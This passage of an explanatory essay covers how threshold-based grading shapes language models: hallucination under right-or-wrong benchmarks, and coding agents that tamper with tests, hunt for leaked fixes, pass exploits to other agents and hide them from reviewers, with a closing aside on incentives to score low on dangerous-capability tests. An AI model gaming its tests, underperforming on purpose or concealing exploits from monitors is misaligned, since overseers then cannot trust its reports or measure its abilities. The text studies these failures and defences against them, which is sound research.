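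The same question arises for managers whose firms use this year's results to set next year's targets. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that tests in earlier studies can find a ratchet effect where there is none. Raising targets after good years gives managers a reason to hold back, but this doesn't prove that they do. Results tend to fall after an unusually lucky year even if everyone works just as hard.

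### What last year's output tells the employer

Raising a target after a good year can be sensible. An employer that never looked at past results would keep overpaying for easy jobs and underpaying for hard ones, and operators would still idle on jobs like the hinge bases. Some of the loss in Roy's shop came from prices that were too low, and a promise never to change any price would have kept them low.

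However, the worker still has a reason to hold back even when the employer has good reasons for adjusting the target. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* models a job whose difficulty neither the worker nor the employer knows at the start. If the worker secretly slacks, he produces less, and the employer concludes that the job is hard and offers better terms. To prevent this, the employer has to make pay rise more steeply with output in the first period. But then the worker may do too much, because he can collect the extra pay and quit if the employer decides that the job is easy. Bhaskar finds that when the worker can choose any level of effort, no pay scheme can get him to choose an intermediate one in the first period.

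An employer can reduce the problem by learning from results that the worker doesn't control. It could base a drill operator's price on the output of people doing similar work elsewhere, so that his own speed has little effect on his future pay. In the envelope experiment, making the rate depend on seven people largely had this effect until they were allowed to talk. The operators would find it harder to jointly influence a price based on another factory, but that price would be less accurate if the machines or materials there were different.

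## Right-or-wrong grading of language models

Roy's drill operators turned in less than they could make because high output might have brought a price cut. A language model graded only on its correct answers, by contrast, scores best by answering every question, even those it can't answer reliably. Language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, often state plausible falsehoods that researchers call *hallucinations*.

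In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that such answers persist because of how developers test models. Most *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know", even though the guess has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

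Guessing raises scores much more on multiple-choice questions. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at random on those 40 and on average scores 70, so it ranks higher despite making 30 errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because any answer with a chance of being right has an expected score above the zero given for abstaining.

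Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. The same four researchers developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

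### A penalty that sets the threshold

The designer can discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and the designer wants the model to answer only if its chance of being right, *p*, is above a threshold *t*. The right penalty for an error is *t*/(1 − *t*), because answering then pays on average only when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

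Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. (The 2025 preprint lists 2 for 75 per cent, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has a threshold of zero, so every guess is worthwhile.

The *Nature* article uses a version without negative marks, in which a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention *t*. Each score is the earlier one multiplied by (1 − *t*), plus *t*, so the best response is the same.

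OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the preprint, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The table applies different penalties to their results, in points per 100 questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 | 100 |
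| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini ranks first only when errors are almost free. It got two more questions right than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong, so any penalty above about 0.04 of a point reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 or 3, both models would have scored more by never answering. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46 per cent of the questions it answered, and with a penalty of 1 an answer needs better than even odds. These results come from a test without penalties, so they can't tell us whether either model would have answered less if the question had mentioned one.

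Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does best when it is high, one that usually answers does best when it is low, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty lets one model do best at every level by adjusting how often it answers. They also want to change the popular benchmarks, because a model that admits uncertainty may do well on a new hallucination test but still lose on all the others.

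### What models do when they see the penalty

The proposal depends on models responding to the stated rule. For the *Nature* article, Kalai and his co-authors tested it on four of the most capable models available. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

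Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties for wrong answers. They tested penalties from 0.1 to 100 on three benchmarks, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99 per cent sure. The models answered nearly everything at every penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

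Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, then applied the rule for them, counting an answer only if the stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in the main comparison. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-4.1-mini from −0.85 to −0.17. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer.

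However, even with the rule applied for it, every model scored below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. The models' stated confidence was much too high. GPT-4.1-mini claimed to be 91 per cent sure on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 84 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it. On this benchmark, the models seem to have estimated it badly as well as failing to act on it.

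### Paying a model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve these decisions with a better prompt, the instructions given to a model. They asked the model for its confidence level, listed principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, and told it that a correct answer would score 1, an error −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If *p* is the probability of being correct, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) is above 0.4, so the implied threshold is 70 per cent.

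They tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini. The last column applies the payoffs above to every prompt, although only the I-CALM prompt included them.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Errors among the answers | Points per 100 questions |
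|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | −5 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 34 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 45 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 40 |

With I-CALM, the model withheld 64 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81 per cent of those that would have been right. This was much better than the bare question, but the model still answered too often for the announced payoffs and would have scored higher by always abstaining. The plain instruction to say "I don't know" scored best, although it lost more than half of the correct answers. It was also unreliable, making Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, abstain on 99.8 per cent of the questions.

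Zong and colleagues judge the prompts mainly by whether they get a model to withhold its wrong answers. On this measure, averaged over three models, I-CALM did 28.7 per cent better than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. For GPT-5 mini alone, ranking the answers by stated confidence and withholding the lowest did slightly better than I-CALM. The payoff for abstaining had the largest effect of any part of the prompt.

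### Naming the option to abstain

Moon tested whether models respond to the size of the threshold or only to the wording around it. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of their training. Each version answered 500 factual questions under the *Nature* article's rule. In half of the tests, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average share of questions on which the models abstained was:

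| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75 per cent, the extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent barely changed abstention when the line was included and slightly lowered it when the line was left out. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a 75 per cent threshold, abstention was 35 per cent under one paraphrase of the rule and 10 per cent under another. With no threshold and a simple invitation to say "I don't know", abstention was 55 per cent.

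A higher threshold can't raise abstention much when models already abstain on 93 per cent of questions. But abstention also didn't rise without the extra line, when it had plenty of room to do so. In four other models that Moon tested, abstention with the line stayed between 38 and 66 per cent, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

The models' responses to individual questions also suggested that they weren't following the rule. If a model's confidence in its answer stays the same, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models did this on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and one version did it on 40 per cent.

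These results seem to conflict with I-CALM, where the reward for abstaining was the most effective part of the prompt. Moon suggests that models may respond to whether abstaining earns anything, but much less to how much it earns. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is following a threshold. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The four frontier models in the *Nature* article did abstain more as the threshold rose.

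### Not knowing and not applying the rule

A model can score badly under a stated threshold because it doesn't know the answers, because it can't tell which of its answers are right, or because it makes poor use of what it can tell. Moon's results allow a rough estimate of how much each of these matters. The next table uses the *Nature* scale with a threshold of 50 per cent, on which an abstention earns half a point, and averages over the 12 versions:

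| Policy | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 50.0 |
| The models' own decisions, with the "I abstain" line | 52.5 |
| A threshold applied from outside | 59.2 |
| Answering exactly those questions the model would get right | 73.7 |
| Knowing every answer | 100.0 |

For the outside threshold, Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct. Moon then used a statistical procedure and answers already marked right or wrong to convert the response into a calibrated probability that the answer was correct. The answer counted only if that probability was above 50 per cent.

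Most of the shortfall, about 26 points, comes from not knowing the answers. Another 14.5 points come from not being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, at least by this method. The remaining 6.7 points are the gap between the outside threshold and the models' own decisions. This gap reflects more than a failure to apply the rule, because the outside threshold used the marked answers, while the models may have underestimated their chances on nearly every question.

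Moon therefore also tested the rule directly, by telling the models the probability that their answer was correct and asking whether to give it or abstain. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right is worth giving at a threshold of 50 per cent but not at 90 per cent. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two of the four model families weighed their own opinion of the answer as well as the stated probability, which makes the test less reliable for them.

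Some larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, although on a smaller set of questions, so it could partly apply the rule when it was given a probability. But when it had to estimate the probability that its own answers were right, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased its abstentions by only 3.4 percentage points.

Applying the threshold from outside the model guarantees that the model never answers more questions when the threshold rises, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. Moon also fitted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and used them on PopQA, which has more obscure questions. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the models answered 29 per cent of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained.

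### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also put the penalty into training. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's responses and adjusts the model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. If the penalty is always the same, training rewards the model for learning the matching threshold. But it doesn't reward the model for distinguishing an answer that is 76 per cent likely to be right from one that is 99 per cent likely, since both are above a threshold of 75 per cent.

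Averaging the reward over many thresholds solves this problem. Suppose the model gives an answer together with a confidence *c*, and the program applies every threshold *t* from 0 to 1 in turn. If *c* is above *t*, the answer counts, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Otherwise the program treats the response as an abstention, which earns *t*. A right answer then earns *c* + (1 − *c*²)/2 on average over all the thresholds, and a wrong one earns (1 − *c*²)/2. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

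average reward = ½ + ½ × [*y* − (*y* − *c*)²]

The squared term is the same as in the quadratic score used in forecasting contests. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest expected score by reporting its true confidence. If an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, the model's expected score is 0.68 if it reports 60 per cent, 0.60 if it reports certainty and 0.50 if it reports having no idea.

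The separate *y* in the formula rewards the model for answering correctly. With the squared term alone, a model could earn the highest reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Under the full formula, that response earns 0.5, while an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns (1 + *p*²)/2 on average if the model honestly reports *p* as its confidence.

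A designer who worries most about confident errors can give more weight to the high thresholds. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of single-threshold scores, a result that goes back to the statistician Mark Schervish in 1989. Averaging the version with penalties also rewards honesty, but a wrong answer given with complete certainty would lose infinitely many points.

A model trained in this way only has to output its confidence, and its users can decide how much is enough. The evidence so far, mostly from Moon's short summaries of other studies, favours this approach. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with the threshold stated in the prompt, but the model's decisions remained insensitive to it. Applying thresholds afterwards to the model's confidence did improve the results.

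Training a model's stated confidence may be difficult. Moon trained models to state measured probabilities by showing them examples, a simpler method than the averaged reward. Two of the three trained versions of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, then reported a confidence of 29 per cent for about 99 per cent of their answers. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, but Moon trained that model only once.

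Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds directly, using examples at 50 and 90 per cent. The model answered 31 per cent of questions at the 50 per cent threshold but only 17 per cent at 30 per cent, a less strict threshold that was not in the training examples. Adding more thresholds to the training put the answer rates in the right order. But when Moon also asked for a reply of only a few words, this model answered 93 per cent of the questions, when it should have answered very few.

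Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. Moon, Che and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with abstention as a possible action can produce a model that always abstains. This is another reason to score a model's stated confidence and let someone else decide when to abstain, although scoring confidence won't increase what the model knows.

### How much of hallucination comes from grading

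The main objection to the incentive argument is that grading can't explain where the falsehoods come from. Kalai and colleagues agree, and half of their paper is about another cause, *pretraining*. In this first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and they show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, and they prove that the share of false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate at telling true statements from false ones.

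Birthdays and similar facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out those it has not learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Errors in the training text and questions unlike anything in it cause further mistakes. Some models are also badly suited to a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counted it correctly.

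The grading argument concerns the later stages of training, when a model could learn to say "I don't know" instead of making something up. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing gives the highest score on most benchmarks. They don't show how much developers train their models for those scores, or how much less the models would hallucinate if the scoring changed. Developers have some freedom to release models that don't always guess. OpenAI, for example, released one that abstained on 52 per cent of SimpleQA questions when most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining.

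Other parts of training may also make models overconfident. Moon compared models from four families before and after developers trained them to give responses that judges prefer. In every family, confidence in multiple-choice answers rose relative to accuracy, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Right-or-wrong grading is not an obvious cause of this, although the two versions of each model could also have differed in other ways.

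It is unclear why models respond only weakly to stated penalties. Training on right-or-wrong tests may have made answering a habit that one sentence in a prompt can't undo, or the models may be unable to judge and compare probabilities. Changing the reward in training is a better test of the incentive argument. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) did this, and Moon reports that models trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside. One model trained to handle any stated penalty responded only weakly. So rewards in training can change how a model trades errors against abstentions, but we can't infer from this how much of the guessing in today's models comes from the benchmarks.

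## Pass-or-fail tests as the reward for coding agents

Developers train *coding agents*, which are language models that can read and edit files and run programs, by rewarding code that passes a set of automated tests. The threshold for reward is usually passing every test, so code that fails one test out of fifty earns the same as code that does nothing. A coding agent can sometimes change how its work is marked, unlike a model that answers trivia questions, which can raise its score by guessing but can't change the marking.

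The tests are a proxy score for working software. An agent that passes them without doing the intended task is *reward hacking*, AI researchers' term for gaming.

### Eight attempts at one bug

Many training tasks come from faults that programmers have already fixed in public software projects. To build them, the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, separates each fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its earlier, faulty state. The team, which develops Alibaba's language models, then checks that the tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the fixed one. Training on such a task has four steps:

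1. The agent reads a description of the fault and makes several separate attempts to fix it, say eight.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The program gives each attempt a weight by comparing its reward with those of the other attempts.
4. Training makes the steps in attempts with positive weights more likely in future, and the steps in attempts with negative weights less likely.

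A common method for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives its formula:

weight = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When every reward is 0 or 1, the weights depend only on the share of attempts that pass, *p*. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives them:

weight of a pass = √((1 − *p*)/*p*), weight of a failure = −√(*p*/(1 − *p*))

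If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The pass is 0.875 above the average and each failure is 0.125 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives weights of about 2.65 for the pass and −0.38 for each failure.

| Passes out of eight | Weight of each pass | Weight of each failure | Total weight on passes |
|---|---|---|---|
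| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight attempts fail, the formula divides zero by zero, and by convention every weight is set to zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, even if one attempt failed only a single test. A model with a 5 per cent chance of passing fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. The model learns most from tasks it passes about half the time, much as the incentive from a sales quota is strongest near the threshold.

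*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every passing attempt a weight of +1 and every failing attempt −1, regardless of how the other attempts in the group did. The model can then learn from a group in which every attempt fails. But an attempt that passes gets a positive weight however it passed.

### When the only pass is an exploit

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Seven are honest and fail, and in the eighth the agent gets the tests to report a pass without fixing the bug. The exploit gets a weight of 2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. If four of the honest attempts had also passed, each of the five passes would have had a weight of 0.77. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed.

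Training can select for exploits even if the agent has no intent to cheat. The agent may first come across an exploit by accident. If exploits occur in 1 per cent of attempts at a task that the agent can't otherwise solve, about 8 per cent of groups will contain one, and only the exploits in those groups will get a positive weight. Training then makes the exploit more common, so more groups contain it.

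Some of the Qwen Team's training records show how an exploit can make a model more likely to pass. One model passed the tests in 60 per cent of attempts overall. It retrieved an existing solution in only 4 per cent of attempts, but passed 72 per cent of those. When it tampered with the tests, it passed only 47 per cent of the time, after the team had already closed several known loopholes. These figures are only a rough guide to what training would have reinforced, because they combine easy and hard tasks, while GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

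Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four models on 1,461 programming problems, rewarding them for passing tests that had three known loopholes. A stricter check, which did not affect the reward, showed whether the programs worked. The models had learned about the loopholes either from their instructions or from documents in an earlier stage of training.

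All four models learned to exploit the tests in both versions. When the instructions described the loopholes, the pass rate rose on the ordinary tests but stayed near zero on the strict check. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them. When knowledge of the loopholes came from documents, two of the models sometimes passed even the strict check, mostly by writing the answers to particular tests into their programs.

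Hu and colleagues deliberately gave the model knowledge of the exploits and left the loopholes open. Their experiment is good evidence that training can make a model habitually use an exploit it already knows, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial training.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating in finished models using tasks that they can pass only by cheating. The tasks come from two coding benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. The instructions were to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

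One set had 349 tasks that involved repairing real software projects. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of these when one expected result in the tests was wrong. When the tests contradicted each other, it passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent. On 103 shorter programming problems with one wrong expected result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that handled the tested cases differently from all others.

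These figures come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where one usually exists. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. This need not contradict the arithmetic above, because even the easy tasks had no honest way to pass. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can get round the tests.

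### Looking for somebody else's fix

When an honest solution does exist, harder tasks seem to produce more cheating. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested eight recent models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 tasks from three large public projects, with three runs per task. The tasks involved faults that programmers had already fixed, so later versions of each project would contain the answer. Gui removed those versions, blocked internet access and gave the agents read-only access to files. The study counted the agents' attempts to find an existing fix, none of which could succeed.

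Nearly every model tried. The agents typically began with honest work and, when it stalled, searched the project's history, then its internal storage and finally the rest of the computer. Gui measured difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between runs, and two of the easiest tasks produced no attempts. Developers have reason to train on tasks where the reward varies a lot, since a model learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails.

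Claude Opus 4.8 had only one flagged action, on a task that normally involves checking the installed software. Some of the other models' flagged actions may also have been innocent, because engineers sometimes look through system folders for ordinary reasons. Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that contained the answers. That would fit how GRPO rewards a lone exploit, but the study has no comparison with models trained in environments without leaked answers.

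### Exploits that spread between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they use each other's code as examples. Hu and colleagues showed 14 other models code from two of their trained models. Each of the 14 saw up to ten passing programs that one of the two had written for other tasks, then wrote its own.

With ten examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited the tests in 85 per cent of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. Most of the open models stayed near zero, perhaps because they couldn't reproduce the exploit. But when GPT-5.5's first program failed and it saw the test results, it went on to use an exploit in about a quarter of cases.

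Whether an exploit spreads along a chain of agents depends partly on how many honest programs compete with it. Suppose that each agent sees *k* passing programs from the one before, and that a small share *x* of these contain an exploit. The chance of seeing one is then about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that an agent which sees one exploit copies it successfully, and *u* the chance that it writes a passing program when it sees none. Among the next agent's passing programs, the share with an exploit is about

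*x* × *k*θ/*u*

The exploit spreads if *k*θ/*u* is above 1, where *k* is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying and *u* is the rate at which agents pass honestly. With five examples and a 10 per cent chance of copying, the ratio is 1.25 if agents pass honestly 40 per cent of the time, but 0.63 if they do so 80 per cent of the time. The exploit therefore again spreads more easily on hard tasks.

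In several chains on hard tasks, exploits persisted after their original source had left the chain. In one chain, exploits became more common as Gemini 3.1 Pro passed code to further copies of itself, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

### What else a model learns

Learning to exploit tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack programming tests. During training, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive. However, all the models scored zero on the study's main test of broader misalignment, so the change seems to have been limited.

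Hu and colleagues modelled their training experiment on work that Anthropic published in November 2025. They say Anthropic showed that training can draw out exploits based on what a model already knows about its test environment, and found misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe.

Hu and colleagues observed the opposite mismatch, in which the code contained an exploit but the written reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed these exploits, which were about 30 per cent of the total for two of their models and nearly all of it for the other two.

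### One model, three time horizons

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model on the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

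| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmarks and long-term trends to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

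### Tests that reject correct work

A flawed test can also fail an honest solution. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs released in 2024, was meant to avoid this, and three engineers checked each problem before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

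OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited, or about 82. It audited only part of the benchmark, and these flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the whole. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

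Such tests favour a model that remembers the published answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a detail from a later version of the software. If developers use similar tests in training, every honest attempt may fail, and the model could then pass only by using an exploit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the estimate is right, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3 per cent came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

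### Partial credit and extra tests

Designers can't raise the pass mark, as they can in the strategic classification models of school tests, because the reward already requires every test to pass. They could instead reward the share of tests passed. Suppose that one attempt is an exploit, one is an honest program that is nearly right, and the other six are honest but poor:

| Attempt | Tests passed | Weight, all or nothing | Weight, partial credit |
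|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 100% | 2.65 | 1.90 |
| Nearly right | 90% | −0.38 | 1.55 |
| Each of the other six | 30% | −0.38 | −0.58 |

Partial credit changes the weight on the nearly correct program from negative to positive, and it lets the model learn from groups in which no program passes every test. But the exploit still gets the highest weight. An agent can also earn points for separate pieces that don't work together.

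*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems, although its agents improved programs by repeated search, not by training. The agents built 30 large programs and could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its features couldn't share information.

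In another task, an agent wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search then chose another version that just stored the expected results. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the difference between visible and hidden scores came from programs whose parts didn't fit together, so the difference reflects poor engineering as well as cheating.

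Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more demanding by adding tests that combined features. The difference between the visible and hidden scores then fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach works better against some exploits than others. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those tasks. Like New York's ban on teachers marking their own pupils' exams, read-only access stops one way of changing the score, but the models could still write code to suit the tests they had read. Even when the tests are hidden, agents can still search for an existing solution, as Gui's did.

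### Reviewing how an attempt passed

A reviewer can penalise an exploit that the tests accept. The Qwen Team used a program to check each attempt's full record during training, including the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. Attempts that matched a known suspicious pattern received a penalty. The team regularly examined new attempts and added any new patterns it found. The table shows the average results on three benchmarks:

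| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no exploit detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, exploit detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model had a lower pass rate but solved many more tasks without a detected exploit, which suggests that the penalty redirected training towards honest work. However, the same monitor supplied the penalties and counted the exploits, so the figures would not include any exploits that the model had learned to hide from it.

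Other reviewers have missed a lot of cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models that reviewed the records caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger projects. They sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older software. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate reviewers blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers accepted more exploits when they could see that the program had passed its tests.

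A model can learn to game a judge whose score is its reward. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, using judges that looked at the code and at still images, and the models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that also clicked through the working page gave better results without the extra length.

### Clearer instructions and permission to stop

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating on simple tasks. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under one loosely worded prompt, but 1 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the stricter prompt, o3 still cheated a third of the time. On the larger projects, strict wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66 to 54 per cent.

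Developers can also correct or remove badly written tasks before training. The Qwen Team used an AI reviewer to filter out tasks whose descriptions were unclear or didn't match their tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

Zhong and colleagues also gave models an explicit option to stop and ask for human help. On the larger projects, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, with a fairly small loss of performance on solvable tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Models received no reward for using the option in these tests. If developers rewarded it in training, agents might learn to ask for help with tasks they could have finished, much as some models rewarded for saying "I don't know" learned to say it every time.

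## Capability thresholds in AI safety policies

Some AI developers have published policies that define levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Once a model reaches a level, the developer has to add safeguards and may have to delay the release until they are ready. These restrictions can create an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous abilities, whereas a coding agent is rewarded for doing well on its tests.

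OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields:

| Field | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help a novice with basic training create a known threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
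| AI research | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Outperform human research scientists, or keep progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

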